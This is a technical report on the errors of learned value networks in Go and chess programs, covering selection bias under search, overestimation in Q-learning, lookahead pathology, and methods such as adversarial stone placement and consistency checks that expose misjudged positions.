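# How search and trained opponents exploit the errors of learned value networks

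## How a Go program uses a learned value estimate

A value network is a neural network that estimates how good a situation is. In Go, it estimates the chance that the player to move will win from a given position. Go programs that plan ahead cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so they choose moves that lead to positions where their estimated chance of winning is high. Every learned value network is wrong about some positions, and a search, or an opponent trained to exploit these errors, can steer play into those positions.

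The best-studied case is KataGo, an open-source Go program first described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019). It plays far better than any human. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beats KataGo in more than 97% of games but loses to amateurs. Understanding how this is possible requires a few rules of Go and some idea of what KataGo's network computes and how the program uses the result.

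### The rules that matter

Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures it and removes it from the board. No move may recreate an earlier board position. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game.

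A group is safe if the opponent cannot fill all its liberties. Groups usually become safe by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but a stone played into either one has no liberties and is removed immediately. Even a group of forty stones can be captured if it is surrounded and lacks two eyes. Go programs also use a stricter standard that a computer can check exactly. A group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even by playing any number of moves in a row.

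Computers mostly score by the rules in Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go*. Each player gets one point for every stone on the board and one for every empty point from which paths of empty points lead only to that player's stones. White also gets a fixed bonus, the komi, for moving second. Wang and colleagues set it at 6.5, and the half point prevents ties. Humans usually agree which stones are hopeless and remove them before counting. The basic Tromp-Taylor rules omit this step, though players can choose to add it. Suppose Black has walled off a corner containing twenty empty points and one white stone. The empty points connect to both colours, so Black scores nothing for them, although human players would give Black the corner.

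KataGo trains under many variants of the rules, which it receives as part of its input. The most common is a slightly modified version of the Tromp-Taylor rules that removes enemy stones from areas enclosed by pass-alive groups. Stones that are hopeless in practice still count if the group surrounding them is not pass-alive. According to KataGo's rules page, self-play games end as soon as every point on the board belongs to a pass-alive group or its territory.

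### Value functions and value networks

Because ties are impossible, every Go position is either a win or a loss for the player to move under perfect play. The ideal value function would return 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In principle, a computer could calculate it by working backwards from finished games, taking the best move for each side in turn, but the game tree is too big. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, puts a typical game at around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which gives roughly 10^360 nodes.

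So programs learn a substitute. Dean's account of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016, is clear about what the substitute measures. Nobody has data on how positions turn out against the strongest possible opponent. AlphaGo's builders instead had one of their own move-choosing networks play 30 million games against itself, took a single position from each game, and fitted the value network by least squares to predict who had won. The target was therefore

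V(s) = the probability of winning from position s when this particular player plays both sides.

A value such as 0.7 makes sense under this definition, though it could never be correct under perfect play. If the network cannot tell a hundred positions apart, and the player to move went on to win seventy of them, 0.7 is the estimate with the smallest squared error. The definition also limits how reliable the estimate can be. If both players in the training games share a misunderstanding, the results reflect it, and nothing in the data shows that the value is wrong.

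A win estimate that is accurate for one pair of players can be badly off for another, as a match in July 2026 illustrates. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked professional, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that the handicap was worth 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning, presumably an engine's figure for play between equals. But KataGo had beaten professionals decisively at the same handicap before, and Shin's 2–1 win, with KataGo limited to 20 seconds a move, was a surprise.

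### Two outputs, trained by self-play

KataGo uses one network with a shared body and several outputs, called heads. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, and the value head estimates the chance of winning. Go programmers speak of a policy network and a value network even when the two share most of their layers, as they do in KataGo.

Additional heads predict other things, such as which player will own each point at the end of the game. They speed up training but are not used to choose moves.

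Training repeats a cycle in which the current network, using search, plays games against itself. For every recorded position, the program stores the share of the search spent on each move and, once the game is over, the winner. Training then adjusts the policy head to match those shares and the value head to predict the winner. Because the search usually finds better moves than the policy head alone, matching it improves the policy. The improved policy gives the next search better initial guesses, which leads to stronger games for the value head to learn from.

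This recipe needed little compute. After 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, Wu's original run overtook the final model of ELF OpenGo, a program that had already beaten top professionals. Volunteers have since continued the training on their own machines. KataGo's training site lists more than 106 million games in this public run, which switched to transformer networks in August 2026. Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest confidently rated network at the time of their main experiments in 2022, which this report calls the 2022 network. They estimate that it took at least 15,881 GPU-days to train.

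### One round of tree search

Before each move, KataGo runs a Monte Carlo tree search from the current position, which is the root of the tree. In each round, the search follows moves down from the root until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. It adds that position and runs the network on it to get a value and a policy. The search then includes the new value in the average for every position on the path back to the root. If the game is over at the new position, the search uses the real result instead of an estimate.

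At each step where the root player is to move, the walk takes the move with the highest score. In lighter notation than Wang and colleagues use, the score of the move from position x to position c is

score(c) = Q(c) + α · P(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c))

- Q(c) is the average of the network's value estimates over c and everything the tree holds below it, always from the root player's point of view.
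- P(c) is the probability that the policy head gives to the move.
- N(x) and N(c) are the numbers of positions in the tree at and below x and c.
- α is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

The second term is a bonus for moves to which the policy head gives high probability but which the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as N(c) grows. When it is the opponent's turn, the walk subtracts the bonus from the average and chooses the move with the lowest result, since the opponent wants the root player to lose. A move not yet in the tree has no average, so KataGo gives it the average of its parent position minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the square root of the total policy probability of the moves already tried from that parent.

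An example tree has ten positions: the root, six under move A and three under move B. The search has not tried move C. In this example, α is 1 and β is 0.2. The network's estimate for the root is 0.55, and the average over all ten positions is 0.565.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.600 | 0.257 | 0.857 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.225 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.300 | 0.675 |

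The walk goes to A and then follows an opponent's reply that starts to surround a large group, which can no longer escape although all its stones are still on the board. If the network's estimate reflects this, it might be 0.04. The six old estimates under A add up to 3.60, so the new average is 3.64 / 7 = 0.52, down from 0.60. The next round still picks A, which scores 0.757 to B's 0.737, and searches further into the dangerous reply. A second estimate of 0.04 lowers A's average to 0.46 and its score to 0.681. B now scores 0.749, so the search picks B next.

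Now suppose the network mistakes the doomed group for a safe one and returns 0.95. A's average rises to 4.55 / 7 = 0.65. It is the opponent's turn at A, so the search favors replies with low values there. A reply valued at 0.95 looks like a blunder by the opponent, so the search explores it little further, even though doing so would have exposed the mistake.

In a tree of thousands of positions, one wrong estimate hardly changes an average, and unrelated errors tend to cancel. Averaging does not remove an error shared by a whole family of positions, because each new leaf from that family repeats it. The search also samples errors unevenly, since it favours moves with high estimates and some of those are high only by mistake. This produces a selection bias.

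After the last round, the program picks a move with probability proportional to N(c)^(1/τ), where the constant τ sets how random the choice is. When τ is small, the program almost always plays the move with the most positions below it.

### How strength depends on visits

The usual measure of search is the number of visits, the positions the program examines before each move. With a single visit, KataGo does not look ahead and plays from its policy head alone. Wang and colleagues estimate that even without search, the 2022 network plays at the level of a top-100 European player. They base this on the online server KGS, where bots running a slightly weaker network without search ranked among such players. They note that KGS ratings are imprecise because people play casually, some may cheat, and anyone can play the same bot repeatedly until they learn its habits.

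A cross-check estimated the 2022 network's strength through a chain of matches between programs, starting from ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record against four top-30 professionals. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven, the network rated about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional. With eight rounds of search per move it rated about 3,063, within the world's top 500. With 512 rounds it rated about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human at the time. Going from 8 to 512 rounds takes six doublings, so each added about 240 points on average, within the 150 to 250 that KataGo's training site gives for a doubling of speed.

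Wang and colleagues place the start of superhuman play at about 128 rounds per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues put it at 64 in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The two figures differ by a factor of two, which is well within the margin of error for such a chain of comparisons. All these ratings also rest on the assumption that strength is transitive, meaning that a program which beats strong players will also beat the players they beat.

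### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Elo ratings and prediction errors on self-play games both measure average performance on the positions that ordinary games produce. Worst-case accuracy is how accurate the estimate is at the position where it is most wrong, out of all the positions an opponent could bring about by legal play. The opponent controls only half the moves, so a misjudged position matters only if the program's own moves help reach it.

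A value network with a low average error can still be easy to exploit. Suppose a network is entirely wrong on one position in a million and perfect on the rest. Its average error is one in a million, too small for any ordinary test to detect, but an opponent who can reach such a position in every game may win every game. Training can't rule this out by covering every position, because Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions and KataGo's public run has produced about 5.4 billion rows of training data.

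Small games allow a direct check because a computer can work out the right answer. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu trained programs with self-play and tree search on Connect Four and on Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a grid. The programs played both games strongly but not perfectly. When the training also included the correct moves, one program played full games of Chomp perfectly on a 10×11 board, while in Connect Four the first mistake came later.

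In Go, one might hope that a program's strong average play would carry over to the worst case. Tseng and colleagues note that the programs are far better than humans and that an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves each turn. They also note that Go is zero-sum, so a program need not give up ordinary strength to resist attack. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as their target because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

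## Estimating how much selection inflates a value

A tester can predict part of a value network's error under search without looking inside it, using only the number of options the search compares and the typical size of the errors in the network's estimates.

Suppose a program compares ten moves, each with a true value of 0.50, an even chance of winning. Each estimate is 0.50 plus an independent error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the program chooses the move with the highest estimate. Because the true values are equal, this is the move with the highest error. A single estimate exceeds 0.55 about 16% of the time. The highest of ten stays below 0.55 only if all ten do, so it exceeds 0.55 about 82% of the time.

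| Moves compared | Average excess, in standard deviations | Expected top estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.74 |

The expected excess grows slowly with the number of options, N. If the options have equal true values and independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, it never exceeds σ√(2 ln N), and going from a thousand options to a million adds only about 1.6σ, or 0.08 when σ is 0.05. Halving σ halves the expected excess at any N.

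Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this selection bias for decision analysts, who rank projects by estimated value and are then disappointed, on average, by the one they pick. The result does not depend on normal errors or equal options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write V for an estimate and v for a true value, and let t be the option with the top estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

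V(t) − v(t) ≥ V(t) − v(b) ≥ V(b) − v(b)

The first step holds because no option is truly worth more than b, and the second holds because no estimate is higher than t's. Which option is truly best does not depend on the errors, so V(b) − v(b) averages zero. The left side, which is the overestimate of the chosen option, must therefore average at least zero.

### What shrinks the excess

Selection inflates the chosen value most when the options are equally good. When one option is clearly better than the rest, it usually wins even without a lucky error in its estimate. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart, but an error in the simulation made the overestimate seem to shrink too quickly as the gap grew. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises the overestimate at a gap of one standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.54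 standard deviations. For moves worth 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 with errors of 0.05, this means that the program finds the best move 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.027 on average. At a gap of two standard deviations, the overestimate is still 0.21 standard deviations.

Shared errors also reduce the excess. Smith and Winkler's example has two equally good options, and each estimate is either too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option is overrated on average. If the errors always agree, choosing between the options adds no bias. In Go, positions one move apart differ by a stone or so, so a network's errors on them are likely to be similar. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the excess in the normal example shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75, the best of a thousand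 moves looks worth 0.58 instead of 0.66. A tester who treats the errors as independent will therefore overestimate the selection bias. Correlation does not reduce the shared part of the error, which moves all the estimates up or down together.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation. If true values vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the errors have the same standard deviation, the best of a thousand estimates averages 0.73. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from error, so the right correction moves each estimate halfway back to 0.50. This lowers the best one from 0.73 to about 0.61, which is the chosen move's average true value. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions.

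Training gives a value network a rough version of this correction by pulling each estimate towards the average result of the positions that the network cannot tell apart. A network that learned these averages perfectly would show no selection bias on positions like those in its training games. Real networks learn them imperfectly, and a search can reach positions that were rare in the training games.

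### Noise and blind spots

So far we have treated the errors as noise, meaning many small, random mistakes. A blind spot is a set of related states on which the network is confidently wrong. We can't infer anything about a blind spot from the size of the network's ordinary errors.

The network in the earlier example, which is badly wrong about one state in a million, values that state at 0.99 when the true value is 0.01. Its other values have only ordinary noise. A test on 1,000 random states misses the bad one 99.9% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would take about three million states. Judging from the errors in the smaller sample, such a mistake would also seem almost impossible. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.05, an overestimate of at least 0.98 is almost twenty standard deviations from the mean and has a probability below one in 10^85.

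A directed search may need far fewer evaluations than random testing. With 250 moves available at each turn, there are about 15.6 million sequences of three moves. If estimates start to rise a move or two before an overvalued position, a search that always follows the highest estimate can reach it after checking about 750 positions. If the surrounding estimates are accurate, the position would be as hard to find by search as by random testing. But neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so a badly overvalued position often has others nearby.

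The noise calculation is still useful as a baseline. A tester can estimate σ by comparing the network's values at random positions with the results of many games played from each one. When the chance of winning is near even, the win rate over 100 games has a standard deviation of 0.05, which is as large as the error being measured. Over 10,000 games, it falls to 0.005.

Suppose σ is 0.05 and a search through a thousand supposedly even positions returns one valued at 0.80. Noise alone would produce a value that high about once in a million such searches, so either the position is good or the network has a different kind of error there. New games from that position can help decide which, provided that the players don't share the network's error. Earlier games won't do if their results helped select the position, because those results are subject to the same selection bias.

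### When inflated values become training targets

Selection does more damage when a program learns from its own selected estimates. This happens in Q-learning, a method of reinforcement learning that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After receiving a reward r and arriving in state s′, the program moves its estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The maximum picks out estimates that are too high, and the update copies part of their excess into the estimate for the previous state.

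Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much selection inflates a value. If n actions are equally good and their errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, the maximum is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, the excess is 0.067, which the update then multiplies by γ. The excess accumulates because the next update starts from the inflated value. If the same excess c recurs at every step indefinitely, the total inflation approaches γc/(1 − γ), or 19c when γ is 0.95.

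Long tasks therefore need very accurate estimates. Thrun and Schwartz analysed one worst case with five actions, sixty steps to the goal and a final reward of 1, and expected learning to fail unless errors stayed below 0.0094. They also trained a simulated robot to steer around an obstacle to a goal. With their best-performing estimator, learning collapsed once γ reached 0.98. One of the neural networks often overestimated values by 10 or more, although the greatest possible reward was 1. They expected much less overestimation in games because usually only a few moves are good.

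The clearest demonstration, in van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010), uses roulette. A program could choose among 170 bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents per dollar on average, or stop playing for a payoff of $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, standard Q-learning valued each bet at more than $22. With a different schedule for the size of the updates, the value was a little under $10. All the bets had almost the same inflated value, so outliers don't explain the result.

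Van Hasselt's solution is to keep two sets of estimates, A and B, learned from separate experience. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value:

a* = the action with the highest Q_A(s′, a)

target for Q_A(s, a) = r + γ · Q_B(s′, a*)

At each step the program randomly chooses which set to update, and the two sets swap roles accordingly. The method helps because the luck that ranked an action highest in A doesn't carry over to B. If B is unbiased, its estimate of a* is right on average.

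The double estimator tends to guess low because A sometimes picks the wrong action, even though B gives a fair value for whichever action A picks. For the three moves worth 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, the ordinary maximum averages about 0.56, while a double estimator of the same accuracy averages about 0.53, compared with the best move's true value of 0.55. In the roulette test, van Hasselt found no significant underestimation. In a small grid world with random rewards, double Q-learning collected far more reward than standard Q-learning, although its value for the starting state was hardly more accurate.

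Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger took up the idea in 2018 for actor-critic methods, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their value. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and gives both the target

r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

where a′ is the actor's choice plus a little random noise. Both critics learn from the same stored experience, so their errors are not independent and one cannot serve as a fair check on the other. Taking the lower value errs on the side of caution. An undervalued action also does less harm than an overvalued one, because the actor learns to avoid it and its value spreads less to other states.

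Neither method removes an error that both estimators share. Two Go networks trained on the same self-play games may both rate a doomed group as safe, in which case the second estimate does not correct the first. KataGo avoids the feedback loop of Q-learning because its value head learns to predict who won the game. Its selection bias arises mainly when it searches for a move.

### Searching deeper can make decisions worse

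Most game programs before AlphaGo searched by minimax. They estimated the value of positions several moves ahead and worked backwards, taking the highest value on their own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. Around 1980, researchers including Dana Nau and Judea Pearl found games in which looking further ahead leads to worse moves, contrary to what programmers had assumed. This effect is known as lookahead pathology.

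Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, studied a game Pearl had invented to analyse search methods. The board is a grid of squares, each randomly assigned a 1 or a 0. Players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, with one player cutting vertically and the other horizontally. If the last square holds a 1, whoever moved last wins. The number of 1s left is a natural estimate of a position's value.

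Nau calculated how often minimax finds the winning move when one move wins and the other loses, so guessing would be right half the time. With fourteen moves left, a search one move deep was right 60.1% of the time and a search twelve moves deep only 50.1%. Searching one level deeper would have given perfect play, because the search would have reached the end of the game. Counting 1s becomes much more reliable when few squares remain, so poor estimates late in the game did not cause the decline.

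The result depended on how the winning squares were arranged. Nau built a second game with the same board sizes, moves and method of estimation, but gave every branch of the game tree a random value of +1 or −1. A final square held a 1 only if the values on the path to it added up to more than zero. Neighbouring positions share most of their path, so a strong position usually leads to other strong ones. In simulations of this game, again with fourteen moves left, searching twelve moves deep instead of one raised the share of correct decisions from 87.7% to 98.1%.

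The effect also depends on how many moves there are to choose from and how finely the program can grade positions. In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited* (1983), Nau proved that for evaluators with certain properties, the effect appears in any game tree with enough moves per position. Luštrek explains part of the reason in *Pathology in heuristic search* (2008). With b moves per position, each level of minimax keeps only one in every b values. If the evaluator has only a few grades to begin with, the extremes soon disappear, leaving almost nothing to tell the moves apart.

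These effects also occur in real games. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) tested two chess endgames and a modified version of kalah, a game of moving seeds between pits. They found pathology in certain parts of chess and certain versions of kalah, but it was not widespread in real games.

By these criteria, Go is mostly safe from pathology. Its many possible moves favour pathology, but neighbouring positions are usually alike and KataGo's values are finely graded. The 2022 network's gains from extra search are consistent with this, but they are averages over ordinary games. In a race between two surrounded groups, one move can decide which group dies, so positions that look almost identical can have opposite results.

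### Backing up a maximum or an average

KataGo's tree search averages the values below a move, while minimax keeps only one of them. In an example with ten moves and ten replies to each, all hundred resulting positions are worth 0.50 and the errors are again 0.05. Minimax first takes the lowest of ten estimates for each move, about 0.42, and then the highest of those ten results, about 0.465. The program underrates its position because the opponent chooses last, and that choice favours errors in the opponent's direction. If the search averages the ten replies instead, the error in each move's value shrinks to 0.016, and the highest of the ten averages is about 0.52. Playing the most-searched move, as KataGo does, is another safeguard, because a move with a lucky early estimate must keep a high average as more positions are added to it.

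Averaging overstates a move's value when only one reply matters. If nine replies leave a move worth 0.60 and the tenth refutes it, the average is 0.54 but the move is worth 0. Tree search corrects this by sending more of its visits to the strong reply. How quickly this happens depends on how evenly the search spreads its visits and whether it rates the reply as strong.

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, showed that this kind of search can also make worse decisions when it runs longer. They generated games in which every position is a win for one side. Whenever the player to move is winning, one move is sure to keep the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. The search used the standard UCT formula, which has an exploration bonus but, unlike KataGo's, no policy network. They designed its estimates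 to resemble those of the chess engine Stockfish. For each setting, they generated 500 games and compared decisions after ten rounds of search with decisions after up to 100,000.

At a critical rate of 1, where every wrong move loses, more search led to worse decisions at every setting they tried. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves and a lot of exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Chess has positions at both extremes, and they estimated that 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9.

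They also proved that the decline can happen when every estimate is correct. With two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, the right move leads to a certain win and the wrong one to a certain loss. One level below those positions, the share of winning positions differs by 50 percentage points between the two branches, and at the next level by 25. Ten levels down, the gap is about a tenth of a point. A search that spreads its visits evenly includes more and more of these deep positions in its averages, until the averages no longer distinguish the two moves.

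For a search of 1,000 positions, the proof requires an exploration constant above about 8,500, while values near 1 are typical in practice. The experiments showed a decline at much lower settings, but Nguyen and Ramanujan left open whether it occurs in real applications. KataGo's policy head steers most visits to a few plausible moves, which makes an evenly spread search unlikely. Averaging is not the only cause, since minimax also got worse in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. Nguyen and Ramanujan advise plotting decision quality against the amount of search before relying on a program.

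A blind spot can distort a minimax value sooner than an average. Minimax can carry a single false value of 0.99 to the root if the opponent has no reply along the way that looks better. In an average over a thousand positions worth about 0.50, the same value adds only about 0.0005. But once positions from the same blind spot make up half of the average, the move appears to be worth about 0.75.

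## Searching for single positions the network misjudges

A tester can search for blind spots without playing against the program, but needs some way to tell that the network's value for a position is wrong. This is hard when the program is stronger than any human. One solution is to look only for adversarial positions, which the network misjudges even though a much weaker judge can see the right answer.

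### Adding stones that change nothing

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, made such positions from recorded games. They took a position s and added one stone, or one stone of each colour, inside territory that clearly belonged to one side, without changing whose turn it was. A stone placed there usually wastes a turn, so an amateur can see that the new position s′ is worth about as much as s. If the program's value estimate swings from winning to losing, it is wrong for at least one of the two positions.

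To automate the test, Lan and colleagues replaced the amateur with an examiner, a strong KataGo network searching 800 visits. Let T be the value from the program under test and E the value from the examiner, both for the player to move. A value attack succeeds when

- |T(s) − E(s)| ≤ 0.15, so the program judges the original position correctly;
- |E(s) − E(s′)| ≤ 0.10, so the new stones barely change the examiner's value;
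- |T(s′) − E(s′)| ≥ 0.5, so the program is badly wrong about the new position.

When the attack adds two stones, each must also pass the 0.10 test on its own. This excludes pairs of stones that matter individually but cancel each other out.

A policy attack targets the program's move instead. Let a be its move in s and a′ its move in s′, and let E(s, a) be the examiner's value of playing a in s. The attack succeeds when

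- |E(s, a) − E(s)| ≤ 0.15, so a is a good move in the original position;
- |E(s′, a′) − E(s′)| ≥ 0.5, so a′ is a blunder in the new one;
- |E(s′, a) − E(s′)| ≤ 0.10, so a would still have been good;
- |E(s, a′) − E(s)| ≥ 0.5, so a′ would have been a blunder all along.

A human can check the comparison between a and a′. In one position from a game AlphaGo Zero played against itself, Black can kill a group of white stones by playing on the bottom edge. After Lan and colleagues added two stones in distant corners of the board, KataGo with 50 visits rescued four black stones instead and let the white group live.

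The examiner runs on the same kind of network as its target, so the added stones may fool it too. Lan and colleagues therefore gave it a hint. They took the examiner's best move in s, played it in s′, and had the examiner evaluate the result. The value of s′ became

max( E(s′), 1 − E(s′ after the hinted move) )

The subtraction is there because the opponent moves next. With the hint, even a program used to test itself can expose its mistakes.

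### Making the search affordable

Each examiner value takes 800 runs of the network, while a program without search needs only one. A game yields about 600,000 candidate positions, so examining them all would take 480 million runs. A short inequality avoids most of this work. If an attack succeeds, then

|T(s′) − E(s)| ≥ |T(s′) − E(s′)| − |E(s) − E(s′)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.40

The examiner has already evaluated s, so the search can first run the program, which takes less compute, on s′ and drop the position unless the two values differ by at least 0.40. For example, if E(s) is 0.80 and the program values s′ at 0.55, the attack cannot succeed, so the search skips the examiner. If the program values s′ at 0.30 instead, the position is worth examining. This filter removes more than 99% of candidates.

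Lan and colleagues also searched each game backwards. A stone that makes a difference late in the game probably also makes one earlier, when the area around it is less settled, so the search can skip that stone when it checks earlier positions.

An average value attack on KataGo's network took 6,152 runs of the target and 68 of the examiner, or about 61,000 network runs in all. Brute force would have needed about 4.9 million network runs to match it, 80 times as many. For most of the harder attacks, brute force would have needed more than 100 times as many.

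### How often the attacks worked

Lan and colleagues attacked four Go programs on positions from 99 games, some between programs and some involving professionals. When the programs ran without search, adding at most two stones caused a value error of 0.5 or more in 98% to 100% of games, depending on the program, and a blunder of that size in 92% to 97%. With the threshold raised to 0.9, which is close to a complete reversal, the attacks on KataGo still caused value errors in 62% of games and blunders in 48%.

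These percentages are shares of games, and a game counts if it yields even one position the network misjudges. KataGo's value network failed on roughly one in 6,000 of the candidates the search tried. Such errors are rare enough to go unnoticed in ordinary play, but a deliberate search finds one in nearly every game.

Stronger programs did not have value networks that were harder to fool. KataGo beats Leela Zero, another open-source program, in more than 99% of games when both use 800 visits, yet finding a position that Leela Zero's value network misjudged took about six times as many tries as finding one for KataGo's. In policy attacks, stronger programs were harder to fool. The attacks found fewer errors in lopsided games, presumably because the winner is too obvious to misjudge.

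KataGo was harder to attack at 50 visits. On 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games, the value attack succeeded in 58% and the policy attack in 68%. Lan and colleagues report 58% in their abstract as the share of games with a losing move, but in their detailed results it is the success rate of the value attack. With so few games, the true rate behind the 58% could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. The policy attack also needed nearly 42,000 examiner searches per game, compared with fewer than 900 against the network alone.

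Three amateurs, the strongest of them 5-dan, then checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and agreed about the rest after discussion. When shown the original move for comparison, they recognised every blunder by a network without search, but only 70% of the blunders by programs with search. The other 30% may well be real errors, but they are not adversarial in the sense that a weaker judge can easily see the mistake.

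The method also works in NoGo, a Go variant that forbids captures. Lan and colleagues used a traditional search program as the weaker judge. The program had lost all 1,000 games it played against the target, but it could identify a blunder by the target's network in half of the 20 games they searched.

### Are these positions realistic?

Wang and colleagues object that such positions would never arise in KataGo's games. Its network receives recent moves as well as the current board, and the added stones appear in that history as if KataGo had just wasted a turn. They add that an opponent who could control KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

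Lan and colleagues concede that they could not steer a program into the positions they found, so the positions do not by themselves provide a way to beat KataGo. This matters less for testing a value network, since the positions are legal and the network's values for them are wrong. The odd move history is a bigger concern, because the network may be reacting to it and not to the stones on the board. Lan and colleagues found that many policy attacks worked because the network relied too heavily on the last move. When they averaged the policy over two orderings of the recent moves, so that the added stones did not always come last, the attacks' success rate against KataGo's network without search fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone and from 100% to 89% with two.

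A more basic limitation is that the search relies on KataGo with 800 visits to detect errors. If KataGo makes the same mistake about s′ as the program under test, the two values agree and the search misses the error.

### Comparing a program's estimates with each other

Some errors show up without any examiner. If a program gives two different values to positions that must be worth the same, at least one value is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman open-source chess program that learns by self-play. They used four rules:

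- In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the value.
- Swapping the two sides' pieces, along with the player to move, should not change it either.
- When only one legal move exists, the value should be the same before and after it.
- The value should stay about the same after the program's own recommended move.

Values ranged from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, so a difference of 0.5 was a quarter of the range. The program searched each position with 400 visits.

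| Check | Positions | Differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but some were extreme. In a position from a master-level game, the program estimated Black's winning chances at 68%, then at 0% after its own recommended move, a blunder that let White force mate.

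Random sampling is a slow way to find such cases, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which keeps varying the positions that have produced the largest disagreements so far. With 1,600 visits, the algorithm raised the share of positions whose values differed by more than 0.75 under rotation or reflection from 0.01% to between 0.08% and 0.2% across three runs. Small disagreements became less common, so a tester who looked only at the average inconsistency might have thought the program was doing better.

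Passing these checks is weak evidence that a network's evaluations are correct. A network that called every position a draw would pass them all. More realistically, a network might misjudge a certain kind of group in the same way in all eight orientations of the board, so comparing the orientations would not reveal the error.

A related check compares a network's two heads. If the value head has learned how well the network's own policy does, the value of a position should equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by the policy's move probabilities:

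V(s) = Σ π(m) · V(s after m)

where π(m) is the policy's probability for move m and all values are from the point of view of the player to move in s. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies this check to a chess network. Its heads can disagree: in one group of puzzles that the policy failed to solve, the value head favoured the position after the correct move 97.0% of the time. But when the heads do agree, the formula shows only that the value fits the policy. Both can be wrong about the game.

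### Positions with known answers

The true value is known for some positions, such as those in chess endgame tables. These tables are built by retrograde analysis, which starts from every checkmate and works backwards, marking each earlier position as a win, loss or draw. The tables can contain bugs. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes checking newly built tables by comparing the number of positions with an independently computed count, and the longest forced mate with a figure that Thomas Ströhlein established in 1970.

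Endgame tables let a tester check a network's move in every position they cover. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela Chess Zero on all the non-trivial chess endings with three or four pieces, about 20.7 million positions. Without search, a strong network gave away a win or a draw in about 47,600 of them, or 0.23%. With 400 visits, the number of mistakes fell to 714. Some of these occurred because wrong values led the search to the wrong move. In one position, a drawing move had a value of 0.91 and a winning move 0.85, and the program needed about 12,000 visits to settle on a winning move. In the four-piece endings, errors were more frequent at distances to mate that few positions share. Training games had probably seldom reached such positions.

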